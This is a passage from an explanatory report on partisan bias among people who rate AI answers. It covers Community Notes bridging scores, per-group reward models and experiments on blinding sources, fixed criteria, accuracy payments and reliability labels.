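X shows a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40, so only the second note qualifies. If 90% of the raters leaned right, the first note would have the higher average rating (0.82 to 0.79), but neither intercept would change.

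Only the note intercept counts toward the score because the other terms don't measure the note's general appeal. The overall mean is the same for every note, the rater intercept describes the rater, and the product of the factors measures approval that the rater's viewpoint already predicts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which fits a version of the model with two factors per note, reports that the intercept could separate published notes from rejected ones, while the first factor alone couldn't. This is the expected result if the system isn't simply publishing one side's notes.

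The model also has to handle notes that only one side has rated. Suppose right-leaning raters score a note 0.6 higher than the overall mean, and nobody else rates it. They may like it because it is helpful or because it suits their politics, and the ratings alone can't show which. Wojcik and colleagues penalize large values of all the terms, but intercepts five times as heavily as factors (0.15 compared with 0.03, each multiplied by the square of the value). The explanation of the 0.6 with the smallest penalty is then a factor of 0.5 and an intercept of only 0.1. A note therefore needs support from raters with different viewpoints to get a high intercept.

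### How well bridging has worked

Wojcik and colleagues compared their method with the 84% rule in a December 2021 survey of 7,387 Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. The new method's notes were also more popular than the alternatives, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

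The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winner's result may have been partly due to chance. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was 26% and didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers didn't test the 84% rule again in that survey, so the size of bridging's advantage is uncertain.

Birdwatch contributors are clearly partisan. *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that they disproportionately evaluated content from the other political side. Partisan motives can still help people find real errors. MIT Sloan reports that when professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 posts that users had flagged as misleading, at least one fact-checker agreed with the users on 86% of them. This is a fairly easy test, since only one fact-checker had to agree.

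More recent evidence on accuracy is favorable but narrow. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. It also cites research suggesting that Community Notes may do too little on polarizing topics, where bridging should be most useful.

X shows few of the notes that people write. In data that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues updated to June 2026, 9.4% of notes written since the start of 2024 had "helpful" status, and 87.1% still needed more ratings. The share of helpful notes had been falling since May 2024. These figures include notes defending a post as accurate, which X doesn't allow to reach helpful status, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). The share of helpful notes among those X could show is therefore somewhat higher.

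Published notes also tend to arrive late. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, puts the average delay at 26 hours after the post, and by then most people who will see a misleading post have usually seen it. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note got a verdict.

Part of the problem is the penalty on intercepts, which pulls the score of a note with few ratings toward zero. Laprevotte shows that a note with k ratings has an intercept of approximately

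iₙ = r̄ × k ÷ (k + 9)

where r̄ is the average amount by which its ratings exceed what the other terms predict. The table shows how many ratings a note needs to reach 0.40.

| Average excess, r̄ | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 9 |

Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that were still waiting for ratings and had met every other requirement. About a third would eventually qualify if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the notes that were at least 180 days old received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

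Laprevotte proposes that X also publish a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on both sides, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a simulation with past ratings, this added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. X occasionally asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, which avoids the bias of people choosing what to rate. Of these users' clearly positive or negative ratings, 86% were positive for the added notes and 91% for X's published notes. The proposal makes manipulation easier. Five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under the current rules.

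An AI developer can avoid some of these problems by assigning raters from both sides to each answer and waiting for their ratings before training, but this costs money. Under the formula above, even a note with an excess of 1.0 would need six ratings to qualify, so the method isn't suitable for answers that only one or two people have rated.

### The same two answers under four rules

Suppose answer X scores 0.9 with one side and 0.3 with the other, and answer Y scores 0.62 with both. The table shows the answers' scores under four ways of combining the ratings. For the note intercept, the two sides again have factors of 1 and −1, and the overall mean, rater intercepts and penalties are zero.

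| Rule | Answer X | Answer Y | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with 70% of raters from the side that likes X | 0.72 | 0.62 | X |
| Average of a balanced pool | 0.60 | 0.62 | Y, barely |
| Note intercept | 0.60 | 0.62 | Y, barely |
| Score from the less satisfied side | 0.30 | 0.62 | Y, clearly |

In the 70/30 pool, the larger side's enthusiasm for X outweighs the smaller side's dislike. Balancing the pool reverses the result, but by only 0.02. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, a developer would need about 3,500 ratings of each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If the side that dislikes X gave it 0.35 instead of 0.3, X would win in the balanced pool with 0.625.

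The note intercept equals the balanced average in this example, so it also puts Y only slightly ahead of X. Its advantage is that it gives the same result in the 70/30 pool without anyone asking raters about their politics. Community Notes separately guards against divisive notes by requiring a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, but X would pass with a factor of 0.3.

Scoring each answer by its less satisfied side favors Y most clearly, as would the rule of maximum equal approval. But this scoring can put too much weight on the less satisfied side. If a third answer scored 0.95 with one side and 0.60 with the other, it would still lose to Y, giving up 0.33 points of approval on one side to gain 0.02 on the other. This scoring also lets a small group that dislikes almost everything determine the outcome.

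### Reward models that keep the sides apart

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's votes loses the information about which side liked which answer. Training a separate reward model for each side keeps that information, and the developer can then decide how to combine the models' scores.

In the earlier tax example, raters on each side chose the answer citing their own side's outlet 70% of the time, which implied a reward gap of 0.85. Suppose a third answer cites an outlet that both sides like equally. The table shows the rewards all three answers would get.

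| Outlet cited | Reward from left-leaning raters | Reward from right-leaning raters | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Right-leaning | −0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Liked equally by both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model began by giving each answer a third of the time, training on the average reward would change nothing. With β = 5, training on the lower reward would make 81% of its answers cite the outlet that both sides like. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle by maximizing the reward of the worst-off group.

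Separate reward models for left-leaning and right-leaning raters may also reduce the tailoring of sources to users' politics, which a balanced pool of raters does not remove. Even if only left-leaning people rated the answers to a left-leaning user's question, the right-leaning reward model could still score those answers. But it would have to extrapolate from other questions, and might do so badly.

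The calculation assumes that a reward of 0.42 means the same thing to both sides. Pairwise comparisons can't establish this, because they show only the differences between rewards. If the developer added 1 to every reward from left-leaning raters, the model would predict the same votes. But right-leaning raters would have the lower reward for every answer in the table, and training would follow their preferences alone. To compare the sides fairly, the developer needs a common reference point, such as ratings of how acceptable each answer is on its own.

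Another approach gives more weight to the group whose preferences the model currently fits worst. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a version by Ramesh and colleagues (2024) that gives priority to groups with higher cumulative loss, a measure of this poor fit. When the loss depends only on the gaps between rewards, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect it. But a group may also have a high loss because its members vote inconsistently, and extra training can't fix that.

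These methods require the developer to know which group each rater belongs to. If raters haven't stated their politics, a model can try to infer differences between them from their votes, as Community Notes does. This requires several votes from each person. For example, a tied vote between a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet could come from indifferent raters or from two opposing groups, and a second, similar vote by the same raters helps to distinguish them. Indifferent raters would have a 50% chance of choosing the same side's outlet in both votes, compared with 58% for raters who favor their own side's outlet 70% of the time.

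The largest hidden difference among raters may not be political, however. If they disagree mainly about answer length, the model could treat those who prefer long answers and those who prefer short ones as the two sides. It would then give high scores to answers that both groups like, without correcting a partisan bias.

Coyne also describes jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022. It models each rater separately, so a developer can choose a jury and predict its verdict. For a question about taxes, the developer might choose six Democrats and six Republicans. For a question about policing, the jury could include more people from heavily policed neighborhoods. The developer can try different juries without collecting new ratings.

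This makes explicit whose opinions count, but doesn't determine whose should. Gordon and colleagues report that properly counting minority groups' opinions about toxic comments lowered their classifier's measured performance. They consider the lower figure more accurate, because no classifier can satisfy everyone when people disagree.

### Approval from both sides and false balance

The main objection to all these rules is that an answer can win approval from both sides without being true. Suppose there is strong evidence that a tax would raise a lot of money. Answer X reports this accurately and scores 0.9 with supporters of the tax and 0.3 with opponents. Answer Y misleadingly says that experts are evenly divided and scores 0.62 with both. A balanced pool, the note intercept and the worst-off-group rule would all rank Y above X. Nobody could detect this error from the ratings alone, because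 they would be the same if X were propaganda and Y were fair.

Raters on both sides can also approve of a false answer because they share a misconception. Many Americans in both parties hold economic beliefs that most economists reject, and an answer that repeated one of them could score well under any of these rules.

The good record of Community Notes only partly answers the objection. When the two sides can't agree about a note, X can leave it hidden, so disagreement usually leads to silence rather than a misleading compromise. An AI model normally has to give an answer, and rewarding it for cross-party approval encourages wording that neither side minds, even when the evidence clearly favors one side.

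Whether this is a failure depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- **Extension:** Raters apply the developer's own standards to cases that the developer has no time to judge. If a rater disagrees with the developer, the developer can overrule them.
- **Evidence:** Raters help the developer find something out, such as whether a claim is true or what most people find offensive. Their judgments matter to the extent that they are informative.
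- **Authority:** Raters make a decision on behalf of the public. Their judgments matter because they are a representative group, even if the developer would have decided differently.

The three roles call for different raters and different ways of combining their judgments. The table applies them to an answer about a tax.

| Role | Example question | Suitable raters | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
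| Extension | Should the tone be formal or chatty? | People who understand the developer's preferences | Correct raters who misread those preferences |
| Evidence | Does the cited report support the revenue estimate? | People with the relevant knowledge | Investigate who is right |
| Authority | How much space should each side's view of fairness get? | A representative sample of the public | Use a fair rule to settle it |

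Coyne recommends treating raters as evidence on factual accuracy and as an authority on political controversy. Confusing these two roles leads to false balance. Cross-party approval is a reasonable way to decide how much space an answer gives to competing values, because no expert can settle that. It is a poor way to estimate how much money a tax would raise, since an estimate isn't wrong just because one side dislikes it.

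The GopherCite team removed raters who often disagreed with the team. This makes sense if raters are meant to extend the developer's judgment, but Coyne considers it inconsistent with treating them as an authority. A developer who recruited equal numbers from each party and then applied such a filter might remove more people from one party than the other. Coyne warns that a developer could then present its own choices as the public's and escape responsibility for them.

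A developer could instead separate the judgments, which is Coyne's main recommendation. People with the relevant knowledge would first check each answer's factual claims and citations, and the developer would discard answers that failed. Raters from both sides would then choose among the remaining answers. In the tax example, Y would fail the first step because it misrepresents the evidence. Raters could then compare X with other accurate answers, such as one that gave the same estimate but cited a source that opponents of the tax trust. If that version scored 0.85 and 0.5, it would beat X on both the balanced average and the worst-off-group rule without misleading anyone.

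This makes it important to decide which questions are factual, and partisans disagree about that too. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne acknowledges that the question has a factual answer but still gives raters the authority to decide whether the model should answer it, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. On this view, a representative group could decide that a model should withhold a well-established fact, but not that it should state a false one. Someone who thinks a model should always report such facts would reject even this limited authority.

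## Changing what raters see and how they judge

Balancing and bridging are meant to correct for bias after votes are collected. A developer can also try to reduce bias in the votes themselves by changing what raters see or how they judge it. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, though mostly with news and research summaries rather than AI answers.

### Hiding the publisher

A developer could remove the influence of publishers' names by replacing each name in an answer with a neutral label such as "Source A". How much this would change raters' votes depends on how strong that influence was. It was large in the Gallup/Knight Foundation experiment but often small in more tightly controlled ones.

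Raters could still react to an answer's conclusion. Some would also guess the publisher, because news articles often mention their own outlet or its reporters, so the developer would have to edit out those clues too.

The main drawback of hiding publishers' names is that raters lose information. When Allen and colleagues compared groups of laypeople with fact-checkers, 12 people who couldn't see publishers' names did about as well as 8 who could. If the same were true of AI answers, a developer who hid the names would need about 50% more raters to get equally accurate ratings.

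The developer would also need to hide the names from the reward model. If raters tended to like an outlet's conclusions, a reward model with the outlet's name in its input might still learn to favor that outlet. But without names, the reward model can't learn to mark down an answer for citing a fake news site, so the developer would need another way to screen sources.

### Rating the evidence before revealing the source

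A two-stage task tries to keep the useful part of a publisher's reputation:

1. The rater reads the answer and the quoted evidence without the publisher's name, and rates how well the evidence supports the answer.
2. The rater submits this rating and can't change it afterward.
3. The rating page reveals the publisher, and the rater gives a second rating that takes the source into account.

The developer then knows how much the name changed each rater's opinion and can average that change across the parties. In the invented example below, every rater gave the answer a 5 out of 7 before seeing the source.

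| Source revealed | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans | Balanced average change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 4.8 |
| A fake news site | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.9 | 3.1 |

The answer loses almost two points for citing the fake news site, because both parties distrust it, while their disagreement about Fox News mostly cancels out.

*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) tested a similar task that hid a study's result instead of its publisher. In one of four experiments, 912 Americans read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighboring states, one with the death penalty and one without. Half rated the study's method before learning the result, and half rated it afterward. Everyone was given the same result, that the death penalty seemed to deter murder. The table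 shows the average ratings of the method on a scale from 1 to 7. "Skeptics" and "believers" are people one standard deviation below and above the average in how effective they thought the death penalty was before the experiment.

| Prior belief about deterrence | Rated before the result | Rated after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Believers | 5.19 | 5.32 |

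People who didn't know the study's result rated its method almost the same, whatever they believed. Among those who knew the result, skeptics rated the method 1.2 points lower than believers, mostly because skeptics marked the study down.

These results are harder to explain as reasonable distrust than those of the 1979 death penalty experiment. A surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a study's conclusion, but participants were also asked whether ten pairs of states is a large enough sample, and a surprising result has no bearing on that. Some of the other questions were broader, such as how valid participants would find the results. Celniker averaged all the answers because they were closely related, so the table doesn't show the narrow questions separately.

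Knowing the result did affect people's later judgments. Once everyone had seen it, participants rated the study's overall credibility. Among people who had rated the method first, credibility ratings were 0.10 points higher for each additional point of support for capital punishment on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 points among the others. Judging the method first therefore reduced this relationship by more than half.

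Some people also seem to have partly discounted their own favorable rating of the method. Those with low support for capital punishment found the study 0.55 points more credible if they had rated the method first, but their higher opinion of the method should have raised the study's credibility by 0.80. Celniker suggests that people who have judged a method without knowing its result may feel objective, and therefore entitled to dismiss the result.

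The size of the benefit also depends on the topic. In an experiment about whether trigger warnings reduce anxiety, judging the method first weakened the influence of people's prior support on their quality ratings, but by much less. It had no significant effect on credibility.

A partial reduction in bias may not be enough, because training can amplify the remaining bias. In the earlier tax example, raters chose the answer citing their own side's outlet 70% of the time. If a two-stage task reduced the log-odds of that choice by the same proportion as in the death penalty experiment, they would choose it 59% of the time. With 65% of raters leaning left and β = 5, the model would then cite the left-leaning outlet 63% of the time instead of 77%. But if only left-leaning people rated answers to left-leaning users, the model would cite that outlet to those users 86% of the time, down from 99%.

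A developer can hide an AI answer's sources from raters more easily than its conclusion, because raters have to read the answer to judge it. One option is to show raters a cited study's method before the answer that relies on it. This would take more time, and would work only for answers based on a few identifiable studies.

The developer should also make the two stages compulsory. Celniker cites research in which people thought they should avoid information that might bias them, but few did when they had the chance.

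### Fixing the criteria in advance

Raters can also reach a biased verdict by changing their minds about what matters, even if each decision looks reasonable on its own. One answer about a tax might have more recent figures, and the other more detailed ones. A rater who likes the first answer's conclusion can decide that recent figures matter most, then decide in the next comparison that detail does, because the answer they like there is the more detailed one.

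Celniker describes research on hiring by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) in which evaluators similarly gave more weight to experience or to education depending on which one their preferred candidate had. Having evaluators commit to their criteria before they knew a candidate's gender reduced gender bias. The original research found a bias against women, while more recent replications found a bias against men. Celniker uses this reversal to illustrate a practical advantage of the method: nobody needs to know the direction of a bias to prevent it. This matters for AI developers, who may not know which way a group of raters leans on a new issue.

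A list of criteria isn't enough by itself to prevent bias. Everyone in Celniker's death penalty experiment answered the same fixed questions about the study, but people who knew the result answered them in a biased way. Answering the questions before learning the result reduced the bias. Raters who can see an answer's conclusion and sources may likewise apply even detailed criteria more generously to answers they like.

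Fixed criteria are easy to introduce, since most developers already give raters written guidelines, but they give more power to whoever writes them. Criteria that heavily favored answers citing established newspapers, for example, would build one side's view of credibility into every rating.

### Imagining the opposite result

A developer can ask raters to imagine a different result instead of hiding the actual one. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that many biased judgments occur because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people evaluate evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

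*Why won't some people listen to reason?* describes the experiment on social issues, in which people read evidence about the death penalty. Some participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had come out the other way. Others were told only to be fair and impartial. Those who asked themselves the question did not rate studies they agreed with more highly than studies they disagreed with, while those told to be fair were as biased as people in the original experiment.

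The difference makes sense if people already think they are being fair, as the theory of naive realism holds. They would then see no reason to change when told to be fair, but imagining the opposite result would give them a specific test to apply. A general instruction to ignore preconceptions about news outlets also had little effect on AI models.

In a later experiment, however, considering the opposite did not significantly reduce biased assimilation, and neither did teaching people about bias or telling them about social norms. The experiment was a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. The message about social norms did make people less likely to choose only information that agreed with them, but this matters less for raters, who judge whatever the developer gives them.

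The 1984 result is therefore a reason to try the technique but not to rely on it. A developer could ask raters before each vote, "Would you make the same choice if the two answers had each other's sources?" This would take a few seconds, but a rater who answered it hundreds of times a week might stop thinking about it. The developer could check for this by occasionally showing the rater the same pair again with the sources swapped.

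### Paying raters to be accurate

Some partisan ratings may not reflect what people believe. A Republican might know that unemployment fell under a Democratic president but say that it rose, as a way of criticizing the president. When people are paid for correct answers, they give up money by answering insincerely.

In experiments published in 2015, two teams led by the political scientists John Bullock and Markus Prior found that modest payments for accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics and the economy. Bullock's team also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, since people who don't know may otherwise guess in their party's favor. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) found that payments for accuracy also reduced partisan bias in judgments about whether headlines were true, although much of the bias remained.

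The reduction could overstate or understate how much of the gap is insincere. Payments can also make people think harder, so some of the answers that changed may have been sincere mistakes. But some people may value supporting their party more than a small payment, so part of the remaining gap could still be insincere.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't always make them indifferent to the source of information. In *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand paid people to judge the accuracy of nonpolitical headlines correctly. Democrats were still less influenced by accurate information from Republicans than by the same information from Democrats, so they passed up useful advice. Republicans showed no such bias.

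A developer can pay raters for correct answers only when it knows what the correct answers are. It could pay them for correctly judging whether a passage supports a claim, and mix questions that experts have already checked into the ordinary work so that raters can't tell which ones count. But there is no correct answer to which of two fair summaries of the abortion debate is better. Paying raters to agree with the majority would encourage them to guess what other raters like, and so reinforce whatever bias most of them share.

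Reminding raters to think about accuracy costs less than offering them a payment. Martel, Rathje and colleagues combined 21 experiments, with 27,828 participants in total, to test whether such reminders improve the news people share. Some of the researchers had disagreed about whether reminders work for Republicans. The reminders improved what Republicans chose to share in all 70 versions of the analysis. Reminders would probably help raters less, because a rater's job is already to judge quality, while people sharing news may not be thinking about accuracy at all.

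### Adding reliability labels

If raters distrust an outlet because they are misinformed about its record, a developer could show them an independent assessment. NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its mistakes and avoids deceptive headlines. Its browser extension puts a green shield beside sites that score at least 60 and a red one beside the rest.

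*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the extension in the United States in the summer of 2020. The researchers randomly encouraged some participants to install it, surveyed 3,337 people before and after, and recorded the browsing of 968. After three to four weeks, the labels had no detectable average effect on how much unreliable news people read, how much they trusted the media or whether they believed false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects.

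The labels may have helped the people who read the least reliable news. Among the tenth of participants with the lowest-quality news diets, the average reliability score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% while the labels were active and by 8.6% in the two weeks after NewsGuard began charging for them. Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and call the evidence suggestive.

Participants also had few chances to learn from the labels. More than 65% of the people whose browsing the researchers recorded hadn't visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. The typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where labels for several sites would appear together. A rater could see a label on every citation, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect on ratings. Aslett and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which expert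 ratings shown beside a mock article influenced how true people thought it was.

NewsGuard's labels would be least useful for the outlets that partisans disagree about most. CNN and Fox News both had green shields, so the labels would give a rater no reason to prefer one to the other. A green shield might reassure a Democrat that Fox News meets basic standards, but only if the Democrat trusted NewsGuard. The labels could do more to warn raters about obscure sites, although Democrats and Republicans already tend to agree about those.

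### Rewriting the text

A developer can also remove the language that provokes raters, rather than try to change the raters themselves. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested two ways of doing this with ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning network. They chose headlines that conservatives had rated as especially untrustworthy.

In one experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones, changing Donald Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to his "criticism" of it. In the other experiment, the model had instructions to lower the emotional intensity and suit a conservative style of communication, and it could restructure whole sentences to do so. It changed a headline stating that Trump's action was a license to discriminate into one reporting that others viewed it as permitting discrimination.

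Excluding inattentive participants left 176 conservatives in the first experiment, and 176 conservatives and 172 liberals in the second. Participants rated each headline's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and its bias against their own side from 0 to 6. The table shows how much the rewriting changed their average ratings, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of rewriting and readers | Trustworthiness | Bias against own side |
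|---|---|---|
| Milder words, conservatives | +0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.04) |
| New framing, conservatives | +0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) | −0.34 (−0.48 to −0.20) |
| New framing, liberals | +0.16 (0.05 to 0.27) | +0.03 (−0.11 to 0.17) |

Milder wording had no detectable effect on conservatives' trust in the headlines, but the new framing increased it. Liberals' trust also rose slightly with the new framing. The increase was largest among people who distrusted the media in general.

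Deeper rewriting is also more likely to change the meaning. When other conservatives compared the original and rewritten headlines side by side, they said the factual claims had changed in 38% of cases with the new framing and 24% with the milder words. Attributing a claim to unnamed critics can make it sound less certain, even if the writer had good evidence for it. If a developer rewrote answers this way, raters might approve of them partly because the claims in them were now weaker.

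People may notice small changes in wording more when they can compare two versions. In a separate test, 100 conservatives saw each original headline beside a milder version. They rated the milder versions as less biased, giving them 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1 for the originals. Raters who compare pairs of AI answers might therefore respond to differences in tone that hardly affect people who read one answer at a time.

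Feroz and Kunst also had AI models simulate the participants, using each person's demographic details and attitudes. All six models predicted that milder words would work. o3-mini predicted that the new framing would raise conservatives' trust by 0.54 points, but the actual rise was 0.37. Three other models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to it. A developer who tested a new rating task only on simulated raters could easily adopt one that doesn't work on people.

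### How the methods rank

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they reduce partisan bias in individual judgments. The order is partly subjective because the experiments measured different things.

| Method | Reason for its rank | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the evidence before learning the result | Four preregistered experiments, with large effects on some topics | Research summaries |
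| 2. Hide the publisher | Certain to remove the name's influence, but experiments disagree about how large that is | News articles and headlines |
| 3. Pay for accuracy | Several teams found smaller partisan gaps, on questions with known answers | Factual questions and headlines |
| 4. Reframe the text | One preregistered experiment with one outlet's headlines, and related research on AI answers | Headlines and AI answers |
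| 5. Consider the opposite | Worked in 1984 but not in the later registered report | Research summaries |
| 6. Add reliability labels | No average effect in a large experiment, though people rarely saw the labels | Everyday browsing |
| 7. Use milder words, or ask people to be fair | No detectable benefit to the people whose bias it was meant to reduce | Headlines and research summaries |

Reframing has the most direct support from studies of people rating AI answers. Westwood and colleagues instructed models to be neutral, which improved people's ratings. But the instruction did this by changing the answers rather than by making people judge the same answers more fairly. Li and Aral compared AI answers with and without references, which is close to a test of hiding publishers, but they removed the whole reference rather than just the publisher's name.

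A developer could test most of these methods during ordinary rating work by randomly assigning some raters to the new task and comparing the gap between the parties' votes under the old and new tasks. Suppose Democrats choose the answer citing CNN 60% of the time and Republicans 40%, and the new task narrows the gap to 55% and 45%. The developer would need about 770 independent votes from each party under each version of the task, or roughly 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is about a seventh of the comparisons OpenAI collected for WebGPT in 2021.
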